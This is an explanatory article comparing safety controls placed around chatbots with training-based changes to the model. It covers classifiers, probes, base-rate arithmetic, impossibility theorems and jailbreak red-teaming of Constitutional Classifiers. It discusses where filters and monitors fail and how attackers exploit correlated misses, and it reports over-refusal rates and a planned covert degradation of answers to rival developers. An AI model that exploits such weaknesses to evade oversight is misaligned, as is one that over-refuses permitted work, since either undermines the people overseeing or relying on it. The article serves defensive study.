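# Controls around a chatbot compared with changes to the model: audience limits, disclaimers, filters and training

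## Controls around a chatbot and changes to the model

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages by running a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. What the model writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the product. Chatbots can do harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer, or by responding badly to a user who is thinking about suicide. To try to reduce these harms, a company can leave the weights unchanged and put controls around the model, such as age limits, warnings and filters. It can also change the weights by training, so that the model itself answers differently.

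Before ChatGPT existed, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared filters placed around a chatbot with versions of the chatbot trained to be inoffensive. The paper also pointed out that a bot that answers "I don't know how to respond" on every turn will never offend anybody but is of little use for conversation, a problem that has persisted since.

### The path of one message

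Suppose a ChatGPT user asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user might be a virologist or someone planning to cause harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's flagship model, lists this sort of help among the "dual-use" requests (useful for both good and bad ends) that OpenAI restricts for ordinary users. So nearly every safety measure applies to the message.

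Controls around a chatbot can start with the user's account, before any text is written. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its models, advises them to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card lowers the risk further. The account then determines which rules apply. OpenAI has one set of rules for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, a stricter set for accounts it assesses as high-risk, and a looser set for life-science organisations it has vetted.

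The next control is the input classifier, a model, often much smaller than the chatbot, that scores a text for some property, in this case harmfulness. In the design that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes, the application around the classifier uses the score to decide whether to let the prompt through, block it, send it to another model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or hand it to a human reviewer. Anthropic chose rerouting for Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry go automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that cannot reason well enough to complete the dangerous ones. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, as the virus question does, and passes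 anything it catches to a slower reasoning model.

The company then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees, before the user's text. These instructions can change mid-conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions automatically when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

The chatbot's own model receives the message only at this point, and its training affects how it responds. It may answer in full, answer without the operational detail, or refuse. OpenAI trained Astra to respond safely to prompts that could serve biological misuse, and trained its classifiers separately so that the model and the classifiers would be less likely to fail on the same messages. In higher-risk uses, a further check runs while the model is writing. If the model's internal activity suggests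 that it is about to produce harmful text, the system stops sending words to the user until another check clears or blocks the reply.

An output classifier scores the reply. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for companies' AI agents, puts this check last because it can still block a bad reply after an attack has got past the other defenses and influenced the agent. In OpenAI's system, the slower reasoning model scores the reply.

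Users see the chatbot's reply plus anything the interface adds, such as a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, an error message or a banner. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic showed a banner that sent people with voting questions to TurboVote, a voter information service. A conversation can also lead the company to act on the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag worrying conversations, trained staff review them in context, and the company bans users who break its rules on violence.

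### What each measure is

An *outside control* is any measure that a company applies around a deployed model without changing its weights. There are four main kinds. An *audience limit* restricts who may use a chatbot or one of its features, for example by age or by vetting. A *disclaimer* is a notice to the user about what the chatbot is or how far to trust it. A *gate* blocks, redirects or ends a conversation when a classifier's score passes a threshold, and it is *sentiment-based* if the score measures emotional tone, such as distress or hostility. A *conversation-length limit* caps the number of messages, or the amount of text, before the user has to start a new conversation.

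A *model change* alters the weights. The earliest such change is *data filtering*, which removes unwanted material from the training text before the model learns from it. Xu and colleagues tried two methods. One dropped individual utterances that triggered a safety classifier, and the other dropped every utterance by any author who triggered it in more than 12% of posts. They warn that filtering can backfire because a model trained without abusive language doesn't learn how to respond to it. Such a model might repeat the abuse, since their models often copied the user's words.

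*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It is called *refusal training* when the examples teach the model to decline certain requests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies with high predicted scores. *Unlearning* is further training intended to remove a particular piece of knowledge or skill from a finished model.

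The dividing line is whether the weights change, and some measures sit awkwardly on it.

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour, sometimes a lot, but not its weights, so it counts as an outside control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, reports that in testing the new model had got worse in some respects at handling talk of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt on claude.ai, and left the fix in training to future models. The weakness is therefore still in the weights, and a different system prompt could expose it again.

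A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a probability of harm from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing text. It uses these numbers without changing them or the model's weights, so it is also an outside control.

A disclaimer can be a control around the chatbot or part of the model's behaviour. Fixed text under the chat window belongs to the interface, but when the model writes in a reply that it isn't a doctor, that is a trained behaviour. OpenAI tests such caveats as model behaviour and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or judgmental ones.

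Some measures combine a change to the model with a control around it. Claude can end an abusive conversation as a last resort, after which the user can send nothing more in that thread, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. The model chooses to end the chat, and ordinary software around it locks the thread. OpenAI went further with Astra. It trained an additional, more cautious refusal boundary for high-risk settings into the model's weights, and can use an outside control to switch it on for suspicious accounts.

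### Five practical differences

Controls outside the model are usually much faster to revise. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday, planning to have it quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be building rival frontier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers were furious, and that by late Wednesday evening Anthropic had announced it would openly switch to Opus 4.8 instead. A defect in trained behaviour may go unfixed until the next model, as the self-harm problem did. But the speed depends on the control. Anyone can edit a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas a classifier has to be trained, and OpenAI has to train its activation-based classifiers separately for every model.

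Controls around a chatbot also make it easy to give different users different rules. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the public gets the version with extra filters, while a small group of vetted partners gets the one with the relevant filters lifted. With access through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme for security professionals, Astra completed 92% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw can be attacked), compared with 2.4% without it. Training on its own gives everybody the same model, unless the company trains in a switch, as OpenAI did with the refusal boundary.

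Changing the model is cheaper to run than adding a filter. Training is expensive, but the company pays for it once, while a classifier uses computing power for as long as the product runs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier filter system required 23% extra computation. Its replacement screens all traffic with a probe, which adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations the probe uses. The new system needs one fortieth of the computation of an intermediate design, which itself needed about 50% more than the old system. Together, these figures imply an overhead of around 1%. That is a rough guess because they come from different test set-ups, but the cost argument against filters is clearly weaker than it was.

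The two approaches differ less clearly in whether users can see them. A gate can be obvious. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers who use its models that a suspect user may at first notice only a delay before the reply starts, and that in confirmed cases every later request returns an "identifier blocked" error. But companies don't have to be this open. Anthropic planned an invisible measure for Fable 5, then abandoned the plan, and users can't notice extra instructions in a system prompt. Training tends to be even harder to see. People notice a refusal, but a model that never learned something because of data filtering just looks ignorant.

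Outside controls are weakest when a model's weights are released. Xu and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads an open model can ignore or remove the safety layer. Trained behaviour is part of the weights, but it may not last, because anyone who has them can train them further. Outside controls also fail inside a company whenever traffic bypasses the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this went on for eleven months, until April 2026.

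### How to count success and failure

The *false positive rate* of a classifier is the number of harmless messages it flags, divided by the number of all harmless messages. Companies often publish the share of *all* traffic that the system flags instead. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system flags 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the old one. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the published figure, and it may be much lower if many of the flags were correct.

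The model makes the same mistake when it declines a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*. *Harmful compliance* is the opposite failure, in which the model gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to produce harmful compliance despite the safeguards.

Rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal mean little without each other, because a model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance at all. On OpenAI's tests of biology prompts, the safety score for the most severe requests rose from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Unsafe answers therefore dropped sharply, but over-refusal roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

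Those scores are for the model alone. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards running, using its own questions, and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the questions and grading differ. The remaining 17.1% also doesn't count as harmful compliance. SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that the replies that got through varied widely in risk.

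### The question in dispute

No large company relies only on controls around the chatbot or only on changes to the model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major labs as converging on layers of safeguards, both in the model and around it. The disagreement is over how restrictive the outer layers need to be. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work. It says its monitors for unauthorised actions by the model cannot replace good training, and it aims for future models that never trigger them. Fable 5 instead keeps the dangerous skills in its weights and relies on strict filters to make public use possible. It remains to be settled whether strict filters, narrow audiences and constant warnings prevent enough harm beyond what training would prevent to justify what they take away from everyone else.

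## What detection rates and formal limits imply

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million conversations in a week and 0.1% of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones makes 950 correct flags. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it makes 9,990 wrong flags. Fewer than 9% of its flags are right, despite the high detection rate and low false positive rate, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

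Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With detection fixed at 95%, a million conversations give these results:

| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
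| 0.1% | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

In the second row, catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 66%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) makes the same argument about software that watches for computer break-ins and identifies the false alarm rate as the limiting factor. The same arithmetic applies to age prediction and the detection of distress, though their base rates differ.

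Benchmarks tend to understate the share of flags that are false alarms because they contain far more harmful cases than real traffic does. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, reports that if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. The ranking of the models stays the same at any base rate. So a company can use a benchmark to choose between two classifiers, but not to decide whether the winner's flags are reliable enough to act on.

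A published flag rate doesn't show how many of the flags are correct. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work on content safety at Pinterest, use a formula in which the flagged share of traffic equals b × d + (1 − b) × f. Here b is the share of traffic that is harmful, d is the share of harmful traffic that gets flagged, and f is the share of harmless traffic that gets flagged. Anthropic's newer weapons filter has a flag rate of 0.05%. If we assume it caught 95% of harmful queries, then at most about 0.053% of queries could be harmful, because otherwise the correct flags alone would exceed the flag rate.

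Wrong flags are also unevenly distributed. Pinterest's experts typically find borderline material when they review them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with attacks at 2% of cases, 11.7% of one detector's flags were right when the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were right when all the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks. For a chatbot's biology filter, the hard cases are biologists' harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. If biologists produced 1% of the harmless traffic and received all the wrong flags, an overall false positive rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their harmless requests were flagged.

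### When a flag justifies acting

Whether 9% or 66% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless conversation, h the harm that blocking a harmful one prevents, and q the probability that this conversation is harmful. Blocking gains q × h on average and loses (1 − q) × c, so it is worth doing when:

q > c / (c + h)

A classifier whose flags are right 9% of the time is easily accurate enough to trigger blocking if the harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, because the threshold is then 1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the same classifier is too inaccurate to use for blocking.

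A mild response can use a lower threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ending a harmless chat does 20 units of harm and ending a harmful one prevents 80, which gives a threshold of 20%. A helpline notice prevents less harm, say 10 units, but an unneeded notice takes the reader only a second or two, say 0.1 units of harm, so its threshold is about 1%. The company could therefore show the notice based on the 9% classifier, but it shouldn't end chats on the same evidence. If it can do either, it does best to show the notice when the probability is between about 1% and 22% and to end the chat above that. The threshold for ending the chat rises from 20% to about 22% because ending it now has to be better than showing the notice, as well as better than doing nothing.

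The notice has a lower threshold than ending the chat because its burden falls by more than its benefit. A notice that helped nobody would not be justified at any threshold, however small its burden. The example assumes that ending a chat prevents harm. If cutting off a distressed person makes things worse, h is negative, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would not justify ending the chat.

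A company can't compare a classifier's raw score directly with these thresholds. Suppose half the conversations in the classifier's training set were harmful, and on that set a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic with one harmful conversation per 999 harmless ones, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a chance of under 1%.

The mildest response to a suspicious query is to check it again. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to a second classifier, or about 110 for every query that the whole system flagged for refusal. Blocking every query the probe escalated would be intolerable, but an unnecessary second check has almost no effect on the user.

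### Adding a second layer

Suppose two filters each examine the 1,000 harmful conversations, and either can block. The first misses 10% and the second misses 5%. The number that get past both depends on how much their misses overlap. It equals the first filter's 100 misses multiplied by the share of them that the second filter also misses. If the failures are independent, that share is 5%, and 5 conversations (0.5%) get through. If all 50 of the second filter's misses are among the first filter's 100, the share is one half, and 50 conversations (5%) get through. In that case the first filter is redundant, because the second blocks everything it blocks.

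We should expect filters to fail on the same messages, because developers often train them on similar examples and an unusual message that confuses one is likely to confuse another. An attacker trying to get past two filters will also discard every attempt that either one catches, so even if the filters fail independently on ordinary messages, we can infer little about how they fail against attackers.

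Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence seems to help. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors scored jailbreak attempts, the scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also protected better than combining the two classifiers, even though all the detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

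Layers can also differ because they are built to detect different things. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for training data with three guardrails for finished systems. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4%. Many of these sentences concerned topics such as privacy and political speech, which the filters weren't built to catch. On those topics, the guardrails widen coverage rather than provide a second check for the same harm. But all four filters also missed 2,948 sentences involving toxicity and representation, which they do cover.

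Wrongful blocks also add up across layers. Five layers that each block 1% of harmless conversations will together block about 4.9% if their errors are independent. In the example, that is some 49,000 harmless conversations blocked to stop at most 1,000 harmful ones. If all five made identical mistakes, the rate would stay at 1%, but the extra layers would probably add little protection. A company can reduce wrongful blocks by requiring two filters to agree before it blocks anything. If their errors are independent, two filters with false positive rates of 1% would together wrongly block only 0.01%, but a harmful conversation would get through whenever either filter missed it. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, 14.5% of harmful conversations would get through.

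Training is also a layer, and the better it works, the more harmless conversations a strict outer filter blocks for each harm it stops. Suppose the model learns to refuse 90% of the 1,000 harmful requests, as in the last row of the table. An output filter then stops 95 of the remaining 100 harmful replies and wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones, or more than five for each harm stopped. Without the training, it would have wrongly blocked about one for every two harms stopped. Five wrongful blocks would still be easy to justify if they prevented a serious attempt at a bioweapon, but hard to justify if they only prevented a rude joke.

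### What the theorems rule out

Several papers prove that neither filters nor training can guarantee zero misses in general. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter cannot reliably sort outputs by their meaning, assuming that the model follows instructions perfectly and the user knows something the filter doesn't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some models no filter much faster than the model can recognise every harmful prompt, and that in some settings no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model's behaviour is a mixture of sufficiently distinct good and bad components, training that makes the bad component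 rarer without removing it leaves some prompt that can bring it out.

The theorems don't show that filters are better than training, or the reverse. They also don't cover every safeguard. Ball and colleagues' proof applies only to filters without access to the model's internals, and Glukhov and colleagues explicitly exclude methods such as probes.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes a model that can produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, so any filter enforcing the second ban will be wrong about infinitely many texts.

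A filter can fail on infinitely many texts and still rarely fail in use. Real chatbots have a length limit, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although no general method will build it. People also produce only a tiny part of all possible text. Amer and colleagues point out that for any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of texts covers nearly all of it. A filter that passed the permitted texts in that set and blocked everything else would never miss a forbidden text and would almost never block a permitted one. Nobody could build this filter in practice, because they would have to know the right verdict on every text in the set. But its existence in principle proves that undecidability sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate. A worst-case theorem establishes that a failure exists, but a filter's usefulness depends on how often people run into one. Ball and colleagues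 concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, but warn that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks.

Expected losses can be large despite a low average error rate when someone is looking for the failures. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than the probability that the user is an attacker, times the attacker's chance of success, times the damage. If one use in a million is an attack, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $100 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, even though successful attacks are too rare to noticeably change the average error rate. This bound also holds for decidable rules. The key number is the attacker's chance of success, which can't be derived from a theorem, so people have to estimate it by trying to break the system. The average error rate is much more informative for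 a user in distress who isn't trying to evade anything.

Formal methods can examine a particular filter as well as filters in general. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tests classifiers built on three language models and finds that each has regions of harmful content it fails to flag. This refutes any claim that these classifiers are guaranteed to catch all harmful content. But because the search runs over the classifiers' internal representations, it doesn't measure how often real messages fall in those regions.

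Training also has an average-case limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between raising a model's score for good behaviour and keeping the model close to its starting point. In tests that included safety data, an existing method that generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one came near that optimum, so more sophisticated methods may have little left to gain on this measure. The result also assumes an ideal score, while the scores companies use are imperfect.

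Amer and colleagues show that if a rule forbids a listed action, such as a particular command to a device, a monitor can block every violation without blocking permitted actions, provided it sees each action before it happens and can prevent it. This is useful for AI agents that run code or operate other software. It doesn't help when the harm is in the chatbot's words, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it, which is as hard for a monitor as it is for a filter.

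## Controlled tests of filters and trained-in safeguards

The fairest way to compare a filter with training is to take one model, add each safeguard in turn, and send every version the same messages. Xu and colleagues did this at Facebook in 2020 with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot built for small talk. BlenderBot is tiny by today's standards, but the design of the test is still sound.

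### Both approaches on one chatbot

The separate filter was a classifier that read the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flagged either one, the system discarded the draft and changed the subject to a random topic from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. For example, when a user made fun of old people, the chatbot offered to talk about Gary Numan.

The "baked-in" method uses the classifier only during training, so the finished chatbot runs without one. The researchers ran the classifier over the training conversations. Where it flagged either the last message or the reply the model was supposed to learn, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot further on a mixture of edited and unedited conversations, adjusting the proportions so that it wouldn't change the subject all the time.

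Data filtering, which only deletes the flagged examples, did worse than the baked-in method. In a comparison on smaller models with 400 million parameters, a toxicity classifier flagged 6.8% of replies after message-by-message filtering and 0.2% after the best version of the baked-in method.

To get hard test cases, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with several bots and goad them into saying something offensive. They kept 180 of these dialogues for testing, generated a reply from each version of BlenderBot, and had three people judge every reply. Other raters compared ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to at length.

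| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies on the adversarial test | Raters preferring it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% | n/a |
| Topic filter | 73.3% | 37% |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% | 46% |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Separate classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same classifier plus the topic filter | 96.6% | 51% |

The like-for-like comparison is between the two versions that used the same classifier. Keeping the classifier separate produced 157 acceptable replies out of 180 (87.2%), against 136 (75.6%) when its judgements were trained into the model, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with a second classifier, the gap halved, to 83.9% against 78.3%, which could easily be chance. Keeping the classifier separate probably did work better, but it's unclear by how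 much.

The 94.4% figure can't be fairly compared with the baked-in method's result, because the classifier behind it had trained on the same kind of dialogue as the test and Xu and colleagues reported no baked-in version of it. Its lead over the ordinary classifier mostly shows the value of training data that resembles the attacks, which a company could also use to train the chatbot.

In a test on less hostile material, taken from Reddit threads, a toxicity classifier flagged 10.0% of the original chatbot's replies and 0.9% of the baked-in version's. The baked-in version achieved this lower rate by changing the subject in 66% of its replies. Many of those changes were probably unnecessary, since the same classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies that people had written in those threads. In ordinary conversations with crowdworkers, the baked-in version almost never changed the subject.

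Most of the safeguards had no statistically significant effect on how engaging people found the chatbot. The exception among the separate filters was the topic filter, which avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, and lost to the original by 37% to 63%. It changed the subject in 8% of replies in ordinary conversation, compared with 0.3% for the classifier trained on adversarial dialogues. That could explain the loss, but a version that combined the topic filter with the ordinary safety classifier changed the subject just as often and tied with the original, and Xu and colleagues say they don't know why. So I would not put much weight on the topic filter's loss alone.

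The wording of the evasive reply also mattered. A baked-in version that always gave the same apologetic non-answer lost by 40% to 60%, while the version that proposed a new topic did not lose significantly.

Controlling the chatbot's tone reduced the share of replies flagged as toxic on Reddit threads but didn't help on the adversarial dialogues. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to write in a chosen style. On the Reddit threads, the toxicity classifier flagged 3.8% of its "calm" replies, compared with 16.1% when they set no style. On the adversarial dialogues, people accepted 60.0% of the calm replies and 62.2% of the replies with no set style. A chatbot can sound pleasant while agreeing with an offensive remark, as the original BlenderBot did when it agreed that old people are gross.

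Despite these results, Xu and colleagues still wanted safety inside the model. A separate filter takes extra resources to run and is easy to remove, and they argue that a chatbot should eventually understand that what it is saying is unsafe. In one of their failure cases, a user asked whether the chatbot would kill someone if nobody could see, and it replied that this was a tough question. The reply contains no offensive words, and even the classifier trained on adversarial dialogues let it through. A classifier would have to follow the conversation about as well as a good chatbot to catch it.

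### The cost to speakers of minority dialects

Both approaches rely on a classifier to label text as toxic. If the classifier mislabels text related to some group of people, a company passes on the error whether it uses the classifier as a filter or trains the model on its labels.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. Two others steered its choice of words as it wrote. The fourth, an output filter, had the model generate ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

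They measured the first three with *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any steering, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and with the other steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

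Perplexity can't measure the effect of an output filter, because the filter acts after the model has written its text. So the researchers also had crowdworkers judge continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods, including the filter outside the model, produced worse continuations for African-American English, and the biggest problem was that the text went off topic.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. People who label such comments often don't know African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Real abuse also frequently targets minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity.

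In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared data filtering with output filtering on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. They gave each version a set of toxic prompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and counted how often an automatic classifier scored at least one as toxic. This happened for 87% of prompts with the standard model, 41% after the strictest data filtering, 31% with the output filter and 8% with both. In this test, the effects of the two safeguards did not fully overlap.

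The strictest data filter removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model with under a third of the parameters. The output filter did not weaken the model in this way, but it required generating up to four candidates for each continuation.

Welbl and colleagues asked people to check texts that the automatic classifier had scored as highly toxic. For strongly detoxified models, most of the flags were wrong, which is another example of the base-rate problem. Of the flagged texts from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

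Data filtering also hurt the model's predictions of African-American English more than its predictions of White-aligned English. The output filter seemed to affect different groups about equally on a similar test, which compared text about people of different genders and ethnicities. But the researchers prove that this test can barely detect a biased output filter.

The proof concerns the model's *loss*, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Suppose a filter lets through at least a fraction ε of every kind of text. It can then reduce the probability of any particular text by at most a factor of ε. Spread over a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the increase in loss per token is at most:

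−(1/n) × ln ε

If an output filter lets through as little as 1% of some texts, and a text is 100 tokens long, the loss rises by at most 0.046. The strictest data filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the documents least likely to be toxic. An output filter could therefore reject 99% of sentences about women and still look harmless on this measure.

Both studies used old models that couldn't follow instructions, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers from a current chatbot. But the mechanism could easily recur, because it only requires a classifier that has learned to associate a group or dialect with harm.

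### How Constitutional Classifiers work

In the newer systems, developers write down what the classifier should block before they collect any examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which guards against requests for help with weapons.

The classifier's training starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permits explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. The permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals, because without them the classifier has little basis for learning to distinguish ordinary chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

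A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for every category. The researchers expand this synthetic data by translating and paraphrasing it and by adding known jailbreak techniques. They also use a model to invent new attacks and add harmless text that contractors supplied.

The next step is to fine-tune two language models on all this material. One becomes the input classifier and the other the output classifier, which updates its score after every token of the reply. The score estimates the probability that the *whole* reply will turn out to be harmful, given the part written so far. The system stops the reply at the first token t where:

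p(whole reply is harmful | tokens 1 to t) > threshold

This lets users read a reply as the chatbot writes it, but it also means that one high score is enough to end a harmless reply. The researchers want to train the classifier on its highest score so far, because that score determines whether the reply stops. Doing so from the start makes training unstable, since only one token in each text affects the result, so they begin by training on the score at every token and gradually shift to the highest score.

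If the company discovers a new threat, it can edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers without retraining the chatbot.

### What the 2025 tests found

The paper tests two main systems, and it's easy to credit one with the other's results.

The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any question in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They extracted some harmful information, but nobody found a method that got answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

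The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Its results show that a very strict filter can resist attacks well, but a company could not sell a chatbot that refuses so many ordinary requests.

The second system used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and had thresholds chosen to limit wrongful refusals. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using techniques that they had left out of the data expansion. Claude's training alone led it to refuse 14% of the attempts, while the system with the classifiers added refused over 95%.

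The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Wider coverage may also increase false positives. When the researchers applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, they put the false positive rate at about 1.74% of traffic.

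These results are good, but programs generated the attacks on the second system. Unlike a person, those programs couldn't spend a week studying the filter and then improve their attacks.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also compared different safeguards using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training or classifiers | about 16% |
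| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training can do more than this result suggests, because the test consisted of jailbreaks, against which training is weakest. If someone simply asks for a weapon recipe, the model itself may well refuse. The model without any safeguards also gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of these prompts, so training had little room to make a difference.

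The test also compares a filter built for one subject with general safety training. A fairer test would put the same effort and data into training the model on weapons questions. The researchers tried fine-tuning on successful attacks in preliminary experiments, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They give no figures, so this is much weaker evidence than the BlenderBot comparison, where the filter and the training used the same classifier.

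The attackers' low success rates against the classifiers also come from the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate. The improved method did even better on the same prompts, with far fewer wrongful refusals, but the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype.

### What changed in 2026

An output classifier that checks only the reply will miss some harm, because a reply such as "Yes, but use twice as much" could be advice about garlic or about explosives. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the reply together with the conversation before it and keeps checking as the reply is generated.

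Because this increased the compute the filter needed, they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more capable one. Their first two-stage version sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the chatbot's activations. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

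If the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both stages' raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each exchange in the probe's training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening, because half the examples that begin this way are labelled harmful.

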